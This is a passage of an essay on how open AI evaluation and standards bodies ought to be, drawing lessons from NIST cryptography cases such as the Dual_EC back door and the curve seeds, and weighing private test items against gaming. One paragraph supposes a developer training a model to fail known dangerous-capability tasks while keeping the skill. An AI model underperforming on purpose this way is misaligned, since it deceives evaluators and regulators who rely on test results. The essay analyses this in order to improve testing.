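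Dual_EC_DRBG turned out much worse. It was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. The method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knew a secret number connecting the points could work out the generator's internal state from a little of its output, then predict what it would produce next. In 2013, media reports based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked said the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put in this back door.

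The Dual_EC algorithm was public, and outsiders had raised concerns about it before the leak. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that NIST ignored security concerns in 2006 because it lacked expertise in the area and trusted the NSA too much. NIST withdrew its support in April 2014. The case shows that publication is not enough, because nobody with the power to reject the algorithm acted on the problem when outsiders found it.

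*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the official review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended open competitions where appropriate, better records and more technical staff. It also said NIST had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. The staffing recommendation matters as much as the one on openness, because an AI standards body that publishes its drafts but has nobody able to judge the replies could repeat NIST's mistake.

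The third case is a group of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that much software still uses for digital signatures. NIST derived the curves from numbers, called seeds, that the NSA supplied but never explained. According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke phrase. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) describes how Solinas later tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase. After Dual_EC, people had reason to suspect that the seeds had a less innocent origin.

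In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude to find out how the NSA generated the seeds for the ECDSA curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps". The NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until it got a valid curve. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds.

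He argues that this rules out a back door because it left the NSA too few curves to choose from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have started the clock at any second in 1997 or 1998 and picked any of the first 16 suitable curves each time, it had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weak curve assumed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. It is still unexplained why 11 of the 21 seeds in Valsorda's list that pass every known check were never published, but his count allows for that.

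The curves were probably sound, as most specialists already thought. But one sentence in 2000 about the clock could have prevented years of suspicion, which Valsorda says harmed confidence in good cryptography. The story about the phrase was also wrong, although it came from the person who was said to have done the work. That error is a bad sign for the White House framework, whose participants have had to rely on memory since August.

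These cases only partly support the adoption premise. AES attracted foreign entrants and came into use worldwide. Dual_EC damaged NIST's reputation and raised concern about American companies' sales, as FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported. But companies adopted the unexplained curves anyway, because the curves worked and the American government had approved them. Openness seems to matter most for adoption once people have a reason for distrust, and China and the United States already have many reasons to distrust each other's AI tests.

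Open review can also miss flaws for years. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates for new digital signatures, including HAWK, to the third round of a public selection process. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and halved HAWK's effective key strength by exploiting a flaw that years of expert review had missed. The process still worked, though only just in time, since no production system was affected.

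Cryptographers have at least begun to measure how often selection goes wrong. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* compares two groups of entries from an earlier NIST contest, all those in the first round and those NIST chose for the second, by the share of each now known to have failed. AI researchers could similarly compare how often audits find serious faults in benchmarks with public items and in benchmarks with private items.

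### Public algorithms and private test items

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. This looks like a good model for AI evaluation, with the method as the public algorithm and the test items as the secret key. A system can be open to inspection and still depend on a secret, so officials have less reason to hide the whole method when only the items need protection.

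But the analogy fails in several ways. A computer can generate a new key instantly at almost no cost, while experts may need weeks to write and check a single test item. The owner of a leaked key can simply replace it, but an agency whose 95 cyber tasks leak may not be able to replace them before the next model comes out. A key's owner can also keep it on one device, whereas testing a commercial model usually requires sending every item to the developer's servers.

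A bigger difference is that nobody has to read a random key to check that it's fair or measures the right thing. Hidden test items can be wrong, so they need an independent reader, as FrontierMath's errors showed, and each additional reader could leak them.

The argument for openness also doesn't carry over entirely from cryptography. A good cipher stays secure when its design is public, but a description of how to get the most out of a model may help an attacker directly. Cryptographers can also confirm that somebody has broken a cipher, whereas critics can disagree for years about whether a benchmark measures reasoning.

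Evaluators could still borrow a technique that deals with suspicions like those about the seeds. Before testing begins, the agency could publish a cryptographic hash of its items, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. It could then use a public lottery number to choose 100 items from a bank of 1,000, so that nobody could accuse it of picking items to favour one company. After retiring the items, it could release them so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint. This would prove that the agency hadn't swapped the items after seeing the results, though not that the items were good.

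### Hazardous detail and gaming

Secrecy is most justified when publication would directly help an attacker. Publishing exploits would do this, and a detailed ranking could show a criminal which model to use. This risk justifies withholding the hazardous items and the most sensitive parts of the method, and it can justify delaying a result that points to an unfixed flaw. It doesn't justify hiding who decides, and it rarely justifies hiding the criteria. Because officials may be tempted to call embarrassing material hazardous, the agency could give the withheld material to another institute and let that institute say publicly whether the secrecy was necessary.

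Published criteria are also easier to game, even if the test items stay secret. Suppose an institute scores models on two safety measures, refusing malicious requests and honestly reporting failed tasks, and announces that refusals count for 90% of the total. Developer A puts nearly all its effort into refusals and scores 95 on them but only 40 on honesty. Developer B works on both and scores 75 on each. A wins 89.5 to 75, although most people would probably prefer B's model.

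One answer is to hide the weights for a while. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which the tester announces two possible sets of weights and says it will choose between them at random. If the sets are 90/10 and 10/90, A's score could be 89.5 or 45.5, an average of 67.5, while B gets 75 either way. This gives a company that dislikes risk a strong reason to work on both measures. In the model, hiding the weights can beat any fully transparent scheme when such a company also knows better than the tester which measure it finds easier.

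Even in this example, the company knows the two measures, both sets of weights and the procedure for choosing between them. Only the outcome of the draw is secret, and only until the company submits its model. The risk of gaming therefore justifies keeping the test items, and perhaps the exact weights, secret for a time. The College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes its test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades without revealing the current questions.

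A developer may game tests of dangerous capabilities in the opposite direction, to get a low score. It could train a model to fail the known exploit tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. Hidden tasks help here too, since the developer wouldn't know which ones the model had to fail.

### Speed, candour and money

Supporters of small closed groups say an open process would finish too late. By the time a committee has heard everyone, companies will have released several more generations of models, and in the meantime each company will follow its own rules. Abdu and Jacobs recount that private consortia became popular in other industries around the 1980s for this reason. The consortia wrote standards faster by skipping wider deliberation, but they also heard from a narrower range of interests.

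But open processes vary a great deal in speed. The EU's Code of Practice and the Delphi study both involved wide consultation and still took less than a year. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus" instead of the formal votes that ISO uses. The need for speed is a good reason to let a small group decide, and to let it issue temporary rules in an emergency, but it doesn't justify closing any of the five things, because a group of six people can publish its members' names, its draft and its reasons on the day it decides.

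People may also be less frank in public. An engineer who admits in a recorded meeting that her company's monitoring failed could hurt its share price or supply evidence for a lawsuit, so she will probably say nothing. The group then writes a rule without knowing about the failure. Laws meant to keep advice open can also stop experts from advising as a group. When NIST asked seven outside experts to review its cryptography work in 2014, American law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one.

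That review is also evidence against the objection. The experts, who included employees of Google and Microsoft, criticised NIST sharply even though it published their individual reports and detailed minutes. Threatpost reports their finding that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's cryptographers and should have paid more attention to outside criticism. But it's easier to be frank about someone else's failure than your own, so a standards group should be able to hold some discussions in private, without disclosing who said what or the details of incidents that companies share in confidence. The group should still publish the names of its members, its draft and its reasons, and it can say that a confidential incident led to a rule without naming the company.

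The objection about money is harder to answer, because it implies that openness could make the problem worse. Anyone may be free to join a committee, but few organisations can afford to take part in several at once, as OpenAI does. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies have pushed for complex standards to keep competitors out, and shaped standards by funding research and influencing who sits on committees. A small panel of independent experts that meets in private might serve the public better than an open meeting full of company staff.

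In *Democratic AI Benchmarking*, Jensen and Reynolds (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, propose giving universities, think tanks and community groups the resources to build benchmarks with AI developers and public agencies. The civic groups would contribute knowledge of their fields and publish the results, developers would help turn that knowledge into a dataset, and agencies would change how they use AI in response to the results. Charitable foundations would pay for several such projects so that neither government nor industry controlled them.

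Their own benchmark is a good example of what outsiders can add. It presents models with foreign-policy crises and records what they recommend. Some models favoured force much more often than others. A general test of knowledge or reasoning wouldn't have revealed this, and a software company might not know which recommendations a diplomat would consider dangerous.

The plan has weaknesses that Jensen and Reynolds partly acknowledge. Many community groups would need training before they could contribute, and developers would still have most of the technical skill and money. Civic groups don't always serve democracy, and the report cites research on how the Nazi party took over parts of Germany's civic life. Foundations also have their own priorities. Few community groups could help write the tasks for the exploit test, but a hospital association could help decide how much risk is acceptable,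 because its members would suffer from the attacks.

The money objection is therefore a good reason to restrict who decides. People with a large financial stake could comment but not vote, and the standards body could pay small organisations for their time. Neither measure requires keeping the membership list or the draft secret. If anything, the public needs to see both even more when a few wealthy organisations are likely to dominate.

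### Reassurance without constraint

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence think that evaluation regimes do more harm than good, even if people build them openly. They argue that a test constrains a company only if a law specifies what must happen after a bad result. They say that no such law exists and that the effort going into testing would be better spent getting one passed. Many evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and some used to work for them, yet outsiders may take their calm reports as independent confirmation that nothing is urgent.

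The campaigners' main complaint is about the burden of proof. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how to prevent it, so the campaigners say a developer should have to show that its work is safe before continuing. A testing regime instead lets the developer continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous.

Defenders of evaluation reply that the claim about the law is too strong. The EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put duties on developers, and the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model's availability. Defenders add that legislators can more easily require a test that already exists and that people know how to run. They compare this with American drug regulation, which grew over decades before Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked.

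The drug comparison supports both sides. Regulators had experience to build on by 1962, but it took the thalidomide disaster to get the law through, and campaigners worried about extinction don't want to wait for a disaster. The Belfer Center's study partly supports them, since it found no specific public response to most of the serious findings it examined. But the claim that evaluation crowds out campaigning depends on what the evaluators and their funders would otherwise have done, which the campaigners don't estimate.

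In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing a test, a threshold or a result. A government can therefore constrain a company without an open evaluation. Publishing an evaluation in full also does not guarantee that it will constrain anyone.

A simple calculation shows how far a test result can settle the argument about the burden of proof. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The test misses that ability 30% of the time when it's present and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it's dangerous falls to:

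(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

The company can release the model under a rule that allows release unless a test finds danger, but not under a rule that requires the chance that the model has the ability to be below 1%. To meet the second rule, it would have to pay for a test that missed the ability no more than about 4% of the time. If the evaluators publish their methods, outsiders can question the 30% miss rate, but they can't learn from the methods whether a 7% chance is acceptable or who has to act if it isn't. The regulator should settle and publish those criteria before the test begins.
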